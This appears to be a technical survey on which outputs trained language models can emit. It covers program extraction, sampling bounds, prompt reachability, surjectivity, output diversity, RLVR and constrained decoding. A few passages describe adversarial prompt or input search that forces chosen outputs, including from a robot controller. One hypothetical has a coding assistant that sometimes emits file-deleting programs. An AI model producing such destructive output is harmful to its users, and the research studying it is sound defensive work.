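### Extracting code from ordinary networks

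In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted Python code from recurrent networks that were not built out of readable parts. Their method, MIPS, finds a very small network that solves the task and simplifies its weights. It then clusters the network's internal states, labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that describe how the labels change.

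For binary addition, the states formed four clusters, which represent two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. With clearer names, the extracted program is:

```
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    out = []
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        out.append(carry ^ c ^ d)
        carry = int(carry + c + d > 1)
    return out
```

Here `^` is XOR, and the digits run from right to left. This is the usual column-by-column method of addition. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. But the proof covers only the program, and showing that the network's rounding errors never change the answer on very long inputs would take a separate argument.

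MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, counting only programs with 100% test accuracy. The researchers had already excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn. Some extractions failed because the internal states were too noisy to label correctly. Others failed because the network used continuous quantities, for example to find the most common number in a list.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small GPT-2-style transformers. They first translated the whole network into a version of RASP, with one variable for each path that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if a fixed linear step can replace layer normalisation, a component that rescales the numbers in each layer. The resulting program is enormous because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.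 For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines.

The researchers then remove every part that has little effect on the output, and replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations where they can. The program above shrank to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and give the highest score to the most frequent one. An extraction counts as successful if, on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs, the program matches the network's predictions at every position that matters.

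The method's success depended on whether the network could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. Networks could do this for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages, and the method worked on all eight tasks and 9 of the languages. On the other six tasks and languages, the networks failed on longer inputs and so did the method. Huang and colleagues suggest that those networks have no short program to find. They also think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, though one might describe some of its parts.

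### How large must the program be?

An automaton equivalent to a transformer can be too large to write out. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies idealised transformers with unique hard attention, where each position copies from one other position. Every such transformer has an equivalent automaton, but the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count up to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10, while an automaton needs a separate state for each value of the count.

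An ordinary program can store the count in a variable, so this result doesn't rule out short Python programs. But it does affect checking, since Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformers' size.

Some trained networks cannot be written as a short program in any language. Morris and colleagues' transformer, which has 6.86 million weights, can learn any of at least about 2 to the power of 25 million different functions. There are far fewer short programs than that, so almost all of these functions need a program of about 25 million bits (3 megabytes), nearly a quarter of the size of the weights. Patterns in real text can make a program shorter, but a program that reproduces a language model's memorised facts must still contain them.

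### Rules of thumb in place of an algorithm

Arithmetic has short, exact algorithms, so it is a good test of whether language models learn them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts that matter, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different prompt and measured how the answer's probability changed. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

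Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers between 140 and 165. None of the three determines the answer alone, but 158 is the only number whose score they all raise. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind. Their test for a match is loose, since the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly need only overlap by more than 60% with those the rule predicts.

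Some of these neurons also work across formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) looks for neurons that language models use whether a problem is written in bare symbols, as a word problem or in Python code. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) summarises an experiment on three Llama-3 models. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction.

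A collection of thousands of rules is still a program, but it is much harder to reason about than the extracted adder. The adder repeats one step, so proving that step correct covers numbers of any length. The rules of thumb have no such step, so a proof would have to consider how they combine for each pair of numbers. We don't need a proof for small numbers, because a computer can run the model on all 501,501 pairs of whole numbers from 0 upwards whose sum is at most 1,000.

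### Bounds from an approximate program

An extracted program can be useful even if it sometimes differs from the network, as long as we can bound how often. If we prove that the program never gives a forbidden output, and the network differs from it on at most 1% of inputs, then the network gives a forbidden output on at most 1% of inputs. Huang and colleagues require 90% agreement, which gives a bound of 10%.

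To show that the network never gives a forbidden output, we need a bound that holds for every input. Suppose we can prove that the program's score for each token is always within 0.1 of the network's. Then, under greedy decoding, the network must choose the same token as the program whenever the program's highest score exceeds its second highest by more than 0.2. Anything we have proved about the program's choice in those cases also holds for the network's.

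In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used partial explanations in a similar way. They trained small transformers to return the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a worst-case bound that is weaker if the explanation is poor but still valid.

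Running the network on every input gives the tightest bound. This requires no explanation of how the network works, but it soon becomes impractical. If an input is K whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.7 million inputs for K = 4 and more than four trillion for K = 7. A good explanation of the network lets a proof cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds.

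The main obstacle they report is that small errors with no apparent structure accumulate. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each equal to either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1 in size, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Later layers can amplify this allowance and add their own, until the bound is almost uninformative, even though the network makes very few mistakes.

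## Which texts can a trained language model emit?

The last step of a forward pass uses softmax, as attention does, to turn each token's score into a probability. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and −10, their probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.000005. Since e to any power is above zero, every token gets a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it's above zero too.

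The support of a model, the set of outputs with probability above zero, therefore contains every text up to the length limit. This is true for every prompt and every choice of weights, so it doesn't distinguish one model from another. A more informative bound has to account for how software picks tokens, or exclude texts below some minimum probability.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Software often removes unlikely tokens before it draws one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen share, such as 0.9. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. After "So long and thanks for", the most probable words are "all" (0.44) and "the" (0.33), so top-k with k = 2 and top-p with a share of 0.7 both keep only these two words.

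*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) used both rules in some experiments, with k = 50 and a share of 0.9. With k = 50, at most 50²⁰ (about 10³⁴) texts of 20 tokens can follow a given prompt, compared with about 10⁹⁴ for a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, where k = 1 and only one text is possible.

These rules work one token at a time, so they can exclude a text while allowing a far less probable one. Suppose a text has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and one token with a probability of 0.001 that ranks 51st. The text's probability is about one in 7,400, but top-k with k = 50 excludes it. The same rule allows a text of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 0.02 and rank in the top 50, although that text's probability is about 10⁻³⁴. Whether a token is excluded also depends on the prompt, since it may rank 51st after one prompt and first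 after another.

Rounding also shrinks the support. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero. In the common 16-bit format, with the same kind of rounding, a gap of about 17 is enough. These limits are a poor basis for a safety claim because they depend on the number format and the software, and a developer might change either without thinking of it as a change to the model.

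### How many texts can be likely?

Bradley and Vigneaux prove that the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, counting both those that end with the end marker and those that reach the length limit. So, as with the learned priors used in program search, at most 1/p responses to a given prompt can have probability p or more, regardless of vocabulary size or response length.

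We can also list these responses. Adding a token to a text never raises its probability, so a program can search the tree of continuations and abandon each branch as soon as its probability falls below p. At most 1/p branches remain at each length. With p at one in 10,000 and a limit of 100 tokens, the search needs at most a million forward passes. If the listed responses have a total probability of 0.97, all the others together have probability 0.03.

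The list may be empty, though. If a model gives each of two tokens a probability of one half at every step, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The model always emits one of these responses, even though each is far less likely than one in a million.

For the same reason, a behaviour can be common even if every text that shows it is rare. Suppose a coding assistant responds to some request with a file-deleting program 1% of the time, but the program comes in a million equally likely versions with different comments and variable names. Each version then has a probability of one in 100 million, so a list of all responses more likely than one in a million would contain none of them.

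The 1/p bound also applies to only one prompt at a time. If users can choose among P prompts, up to P/p distinct responses can each have a probability of at least p after some prompt, and P is usually astronomically large.

### The narrow output layer

The layers before the output layer summarise the text so far as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output layer has a vector of d weights for each token, and it computes the token's score by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Some models also add a constant, called a bias, to each token's score. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives typical sizes for translation models of about 30,000 tokens and a d of about 1,024.

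The smallest interesting case has three tokens, A, B and C, and d = 1. Let their weights be −1, 0 and 1, so a summary x gives them the scores −x, 0 and x. For every x, the probability of A times the probability of C equals the probability of B squared. For example, the three probabilities can be 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, but they can't be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Distributions over three tokens normally have two degrees of freedom, but here they all lie on a curve. Similarly, the translation models' distributions lie on a surface of at most 1,024 dimensions in a space of 29,999.

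Token B can never outscore both other tokens in this example, because its score is the average of theirs. Its probability is at most 1/3, when x is 0 and all three tokens tie. Demeter and colleagues showed in 2020 that the same thing happens in larger models without biases if a token's weight vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Greedy decoding can then never emit that token, except perhaps in a tie, but sampling still can.

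A narrow layer also limits how a model can rank its tokens. With four tokens, d = 2 and no biases, the model can produce only 12 of the 24 rankings. Training can change which 12, but not how many.

Adding a bias of 1 to B's score makes B the top choice whenever x lies between −1 and 1. But if the earlier layers only produce values of x above 5, greedy decoding still never emits B. The set of tokens that score highest for some vector is therefore an over-approximation of the set that greedy decoding can emit.

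Grivas and colleagues computed this set for 150 public models in two stages. For each token, a fast search starts from the token's own weight vector. If another token scores higher for that vector, the search reflects the vector across the boundary between the two tokens and repeats the check. For most tokens, this finds a vector that gives the token the highest score. For the rest, linear programming, which is slower, either finds such a vector or proves that none exists within a wide range.

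In all seven language models, every token could score highest. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had tokens that never could, but these were mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries, so Grivas and colleagues don't expect them to affect translation quality. The models they searched had d between 256 and 1,024. Demeter and colleagues had found evidence of the problem in smaller language models, but it was already diminishing as d approached 200.

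The narrow layer also makes a model's probabilities recognisable. Many models rescale the summary vector to a fixed length before the output layer, which puts these vectors on a sphere. The output layer stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the weights. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses this ellipse to identify which model produced a set of outputs, even if the provider never intended to make them identifiable.

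The signature is far less secure than real cryptography because the effort of forging an ellipse grows only polynomially with the model's size. Changing the weights or outputs also erases the signature. Checking it requires the logarithms of the token probabilities, and when the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered them, and only for a few models. The ellipse tightly bounds next-token distributions, but it doesn't exclude any text, since every distribution on it gives every token a probability above zero.

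### When the prompt can vary

Bhargava and colleagues call an output reachable from a fixed text if some added prompt makes the model produce it. They call a model controllable if every output is reachable from every fixed text. *Taming AI Bots* sets a stricter requirement, that the prompt make the output almost certain, but applies it only to sentences that a person might have written.

Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to only one response, so a model can't produce more distinct responses than there are prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of up to 10 tokens but about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens. These prompts can therefore reach at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of those responses.

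If the prompt and the response have to share the context window, a response that takes up more than half the window is longer than any prompt that fits alongside it. There are then fewer possible prompts than responses of that length, so most of those responses can't be reached by any prompt, whatever the model's weights. This counting argument doesn't show which responses are unreachable. It also rules out very little for shorter responses, because a model that copied any text on request could reach nearly every response of up to half the window.

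Bhargava and colleagues studied the much easier task of reaching a single token. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most 10 tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which were current in 2023.

The search reached the article's actual next token more than 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens each model originally ranked highest at least 85% of the time. For tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. A prompt of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the tokens the search reached, the prompt length needed depended little on the token's original rank.

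A low probability after one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a token is unreachable. The failure to find prompts for the remaining 54% is also weak evidence, because a better search might have found them.

Bhargava and colleagues analysed a single attention layer to show that some outputs are unreachable. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average, so it splits into one part from the fixed text and one from the prompt. If the fixed text's part points partly away from the desired output, the prompt's part has to cancel the difference. Each prompt token can contribute at most γ, which depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the token vectors. If the difference is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. This upper bound is sound, but it covers one layer, not a whole model.

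### Measuring controllability by sampling

To avoid dealing with every possible text, Cheng and colleagues measure one attribute of the output, such as its length or formality. They divide the attribute's possible values into N bins. The reachable set is the set of bins that a user can reach from a given opening after a given number of conversation turns.

They estimate this set by sampling. If requests drawn from some distribution land in a certain bin with probability at least p, the chance that m independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, as in the rule of three. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, it's enough to take

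m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, and at least N of them. With 100 bins and δ = p = 0.05, this gives 149 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or design. In a check on one of the models, it asked for 104 samples where about 40 would have been enough.

The number of samples needed rises quickly as outcomes get rarer. With only two bins, "safe" and "unsafe", the formula gives about 3,700 samples when p is one in a thousand and about 3.7 million when p is one in a million.

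The estimate includes only bins that the samples reached, to within a chosen margin for continuous measurements. If a bin is missing, we can be confident that its probability is below p for the distribution of requests used in the test. Requests worded differently may still reach it, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't carry over to other distributions.

Controllability requires the same bins to be reachable from different openings. Cheng and colleagues relax this to bins reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings. They sample k openings, estimate the reachable set for each and keep only the bins that appear in all k sets. With α = 0.1 and k = 57, a bin reachable from less than 90% of openings has a probability below 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.25%, of appearing in all 57 sets. All 57 estimates have to be right, so each needs a stricter confidence level than the final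 result.

The main experiments used three small language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with greedy decoding and up to five turns. If an answer missed the target, the next message restated the target and gave the answer's score. In one conversation, the target was a story that an automatic scorer would rate 25.65% formal. Qwen3-4B first wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, then "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%.

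Without examples in the first request, none of the three models could be steered to every level of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B couldn't. The results on other simple tasks, again with five examples, were just as uneven:

- **Strings of 1 to 10 characters.** Gemma3-4B did best, with 80% of the lengths controllable.
- **Sentences with a chosen average word length, from 2 to 10 letters.** The controllable share of the range was 61% for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B.
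- **An even or an odd number.** Only Qwen3-4B was fully controllable.

Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, controllability rose with size on the three tasks tested. Without examples, even the largest model missed the requested formality by an average of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing levels at random would give an average error of 0.33. All of these models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results provide little evidence about those.

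A model can also produce every value without following instructions for a particular value. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation of each image was almost unrelated to the level requested.

Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could produce each requested level of formality, so these failures don't show that the outputs are impossible. They found that the standard requests and feedback didn't reliably produce those levels, which is useful to someone designing a product around fixed request templates.

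### Does every output have an input?

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the main building block of modern transformers is surjective if we can choose its input vectors freely.

The block has the form g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length and then applies a fixed stretch and shift. The function f is the block's attention step or feedforward network, and the "+ x" adds the original input back. The theorem holds for every continuous f.

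A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose a function adds to x a continuous quantity h(x) that always lies between −3 and 3, and we want the result to be 10. At x = 7 the result is at most 10, and at x = 13 it's at least 10. Since the result changes continuously, it must equal 10 for some x from 7 to 13. The same argument works for any target, because x can be any real number and h(x) always stays between −3 and 3.

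In higher dimensions, a fixed-point theorem takes the place of this crossing argument. Let y be the desired output.

1. We need an x for which f(LN(x)) + x = y. This is the same as x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x).
2. The output of LN has a limited length, so f(LN(x)) does too. Call its maximum length M.
3. The length of F(x) is therefore at most the length of y plus M. Take a ball around zero with a slightly larger radius. F sends every point of this ball to a point inside the ball.
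4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that sends a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. This point satisfies x = F(x), so the block turns it into y.

(The proof needs LN to be continuous. Real software ensures this by adding a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to a whole stack of blocks. The result depends on adding x back in. Without this step, a two-layer ReLU network can't produce negative values for an output if all the weights leading to that output are positive and there is no bias.

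Surjectivity concerns what the network computes before a token is sampled, whereas full support concerns the sampling itself. Surjectivity can therefore make a chosen token the top choice, not just a possible one. However, a token whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others still can't be the top choice, because the block's surjectivity doesn't change the output layer.

Training only changes f and the settings of LN, so safety training can't remove this property from the block. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training alone isn't a sufficient defence and needs support from methods such as output filters, which act after the network has finished.

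A test of this result on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, used 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, which the model can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. A numerical search found an input vector that produced each of the 45. So a network's ability to output a copyrighted sentence doesn't prove that it memorised the sentence, at least if the tester can choose unusual inputs.

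### What surjectivity leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to someone who can only type text into the model. Each token in the vocabulary has one fixed input vector, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens offers 50,000 points in a continuous space, and the input that the theorem guarantees usually isn't one of them. Choosing other vectors requires direct access to the network, which anyone who downloads an open model has.

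The theorem also assumes that we can choose the input at every position. In autoregressive generation, we choose only the prompt, and each output becomes the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity then fails after two steps, even if the prompt can contain any vectors and the network feeds its raw output vector back in. Each block moves a vector by a limited distance, so the whole network moves it by at most some constant C. Since the first output is the second input, no prompt can produce two consecutive outputs more than C apart. Real language models feed back the vector of the chosen token instead, so this doesn't show that any particular text is unreachable.

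The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find the input. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it, and finding it could be intractable in the worst case. The GPT-2 search took about ten seconds per token, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed on other models. Jiang and Haghtalab add that worst-case difficulty offers little protection, since an attacker needs only some of the cases to be easy.

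How much an attacker gains also depends on what they already know. An attacker looking for an input that produces a given text must already have the text, so they learn nothing new from the network. With a robot, an attacker may already know the output and still need the input to do damage. For example, they might know exactly which path would make a drone hit a building, and need only an input that makes the drone fly it. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a common type of robot controller can produce almost any sequence of actions if someone can choose its observations freely. Unlike for text, the argument still holds during generation, because the controller receives a new observation before every action.

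## How much of that range does a trained model use in practice?

A language model sampled from its full distribution can produce any text up to the length limit, but a few texts may have nearly all the probability. A common measure of this concentration is the effective number of outputs, eᴴ, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy and pᵢ is the probability of output i. Ten equally likely outputs give an effective number of 10. If one output has a probability of 99% and a million others share the remaining 1% equally, the effective number is about 1.2.

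*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) expresses the effective number of texts as an average per token, called the branching factor B. The effective number of texts of N tokens is Bᴺ, so even a branching factor of 1.2 gives about 83 million texts of 100 tokens.

Most of those texts might differ only in wording, so researchers often group outputs by content before counting them. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), NoveltyBench draws ten answers to each prompt, groups equivalent ones with a trained classifier, and counts the groups. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found that 20 leading models gave less varied answers than human writers, and that larger models in a family often gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

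### How alike are the answers of different models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the responses to vectors and measured their similarity. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8, whereas responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

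Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two metaphors about time have the same topic and a similar style, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Among pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

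Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors about time, from 15 models, by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and 36 other comparisons appeared less often. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but it fell to 1.86 when they excluded responses that offered several metaphors. Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

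*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided similarity scores by asking models for single words. It gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and in 28 of the 96 categories one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When the prompt allowed any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that have records of people's answers.

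Small samples like these show the common answers but miss most of the rare ones. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, about 70,000 per model. The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems. But each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs of rhyming words. The most common 1% of these pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses, depending on the model, so a reader of a few dozen poems would see very few of the others.

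### How many different programs?

We can compare the behaviour of programs directly by running them. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, wrote 108 tasks that specify the format of a program's input but not what the program should do with it. They sampled 32 programs per task, discarded any that crashed or returned nothing on a test input, and counted two programs as the same if their outputs matched on every test. Like the observational equivalence used in program search, this method can count programs as the same when they differ on some untested input, so it gives a lower bound on the number of different behaviours in the sample.

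Training on human preferences made the text of the programs more alike, but it increased the number of different working behaviours because many more programs ran. The working programs included more duplicates than those from models trained only on example responses. For example, suppose eight of one model's 32 programs run and all eight behave differently, while 28 of another model's 32 programs run and show 14 different behaviours. The second model produces more behaviours even though half its working programs are repeats.

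Programs that do the same job can use different algorithms. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared human solutions to 1,000 programming problems with 50 solutions per problem from each of 24 models, and estimated the effective number of algorithms using a version of the entropy formula that allows for partial similarity. The human solutions scored 14.27, the best model scored 4.84, and all 24 models pooled together scored 6.69. Repeatedly asking one model for a solution different from its earlier ones raised its score to 8.83, so plain sampling had missed many algorithms that the model could produce. These figures are rough because the network trained to measure similarity agrees only moderately well with the judgments of larger models.

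### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Many developers train models further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates several attempts at a problem, and software checks the final answers or runs the code against tests. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new solutions or only makes the ones it could already produce more common.

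Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If the samples are independent and each is right with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is about 92%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and after this training it solves A 90% of the time and B almost never. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from more than 99% to 50%.

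Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning: the trained models did better with one try, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

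Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' output distribution. On one competition, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. On two sample problems, the base model gave the trained model's responses about as high a probability as its own more likely responses. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's solutions, improved results at every value of k.

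*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason standard training might keep a model within the base model's range. The model learns only from its own attempts, so if none of them solves a problem, there is no success to reinforce. The paper argues that training with a curriculum can overcome this.

The support contains every text, so being "within the support" can't be the real limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries. Their claim is about solutions that appear within a realistic number of tries, such as 128 or 1,024. Whether training can enlarge that set is an empirical question.

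In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a base model with 7 billion weights had failed in all 256 tries. Early in training, the model became able to solve some of these problems, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so average pass@256 still fell.

They attribute the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, p is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. They therefore shifted training towards problems on which all eight attempts had failed. On those problems, training can only make the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for other attempts. With this method, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. The largest gain, on a mathematics competition,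 was from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three problems out of 30.

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, it has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the apparently new solutions may have been rare ones that the first test missed.

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the trained models only need more training to pull ahead. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, repeating the same training didn't help. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

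In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that such losses are unavoidable in a simplified mathematical model. Each attempt uses one of several strategies, and training shifts probability towards the strategies with the highest average success. If each strategy can solve some problems that no other can, any gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of solving some problem. Suppose one strategy always solves eight of ten problems and another always solves the other two. Changing their probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10% raises pass@1 from 50% to 74%, but lowers the chance of solving each of the last two problems from 50% to 10%.

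The theorem doesn't apply when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because shifting to it makes no problem harder. Liu also assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, so the theorem doesn't cover whether training can create or improve a strategy.

By late 2026, there is good evidence that standard training of this kind mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and can lose rare ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also concludes that such training changes a model's outputs more than its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Researchers still disagree about how far better training methods can add solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model can no longer solve, along with its final score, and suggests distillation, search and tool use to expand what it can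 solve. The main experiments used open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, so they don't settle the question for the leading models.

Which side is right may matter little for a safety claim, because even if training only shifts probability among outputs the model could already produce, it can make a one-in-a-million output common.

### Search reaches further than sampling

Software can also reach rare programs without changing the model's weights. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, repeats three steps:

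1. A language model writes a new program, usually by modifying earlier ones.
2. An automatic evaluator runs the program and scores the result.
3. The software keeps the best programs and uses them in later prompts.

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line.

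The scores make this much more effective than repeated sampling. Suppose a successful program needs ten changes to a simple starting program, and each change has an independent 1% chance of appearing in a sample. All ten would appear together about once in 10²⁰ samples. If each change raises the score, the search can keep each one it finds and collect all ten in at most about 1,000 samples on average. This advantage disappears if the score rises only when all ten changes are in place.

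AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can modify many parts of a program instead of a single function (*ImprovEvolve*, 2026). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found better constructions for about 20% of more than 50 open mathematical problems.

*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) includes a first-hand account by mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve to look for large hypercubes, which generalise squares and cubes to more dimensions, inside networks whose points are the possible orderings of n objects. For n = 10, there are more than 3.6 million points and vastly more ways to choose a set of them, so they searched for short Python programs that describe such sets. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that did much better than any they had found before and seemed to produce large hypercubes for every n. The mathematicians then had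 to work out why it succeeded.

The language model doesn't learn during such a search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve uses an existing model without training it on the problem. The paper uses a similar system to find tables of 0s and 1s that contain as many 1s as possible while avoiding certain patterns. The final program may be extremely unlikely after the first prompt but fairly likely after a prompt that contains a similar program.

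Sampling and search, like tests, can only raise the lower bound on what a system can produce. A different prompt, further training or a longer search might still produce a program that nobody has seen.

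## Can a model's output be confined to a chosen set of programs?

Sampling can miss programs that a model is able to produce, so developers who need a firm limit can instead choose a set of acceptable outputs and design the surrounding software to return only those. Sets that a grammar describes are the easiest to enforce. The usual method is constrained decoding, which removes tokens the grammar doesn't allow before the software picks the next one.

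### Masking tokens

Constrained decoding adds a few operations to each step of generation:

1. A parser that can handle unfinished text reads the output so far.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, the parser works out whether the text plus that token could still be continued to a valid string. The end marker passes only if the text is already complete.
3. The software masks all the other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
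4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token as usual.

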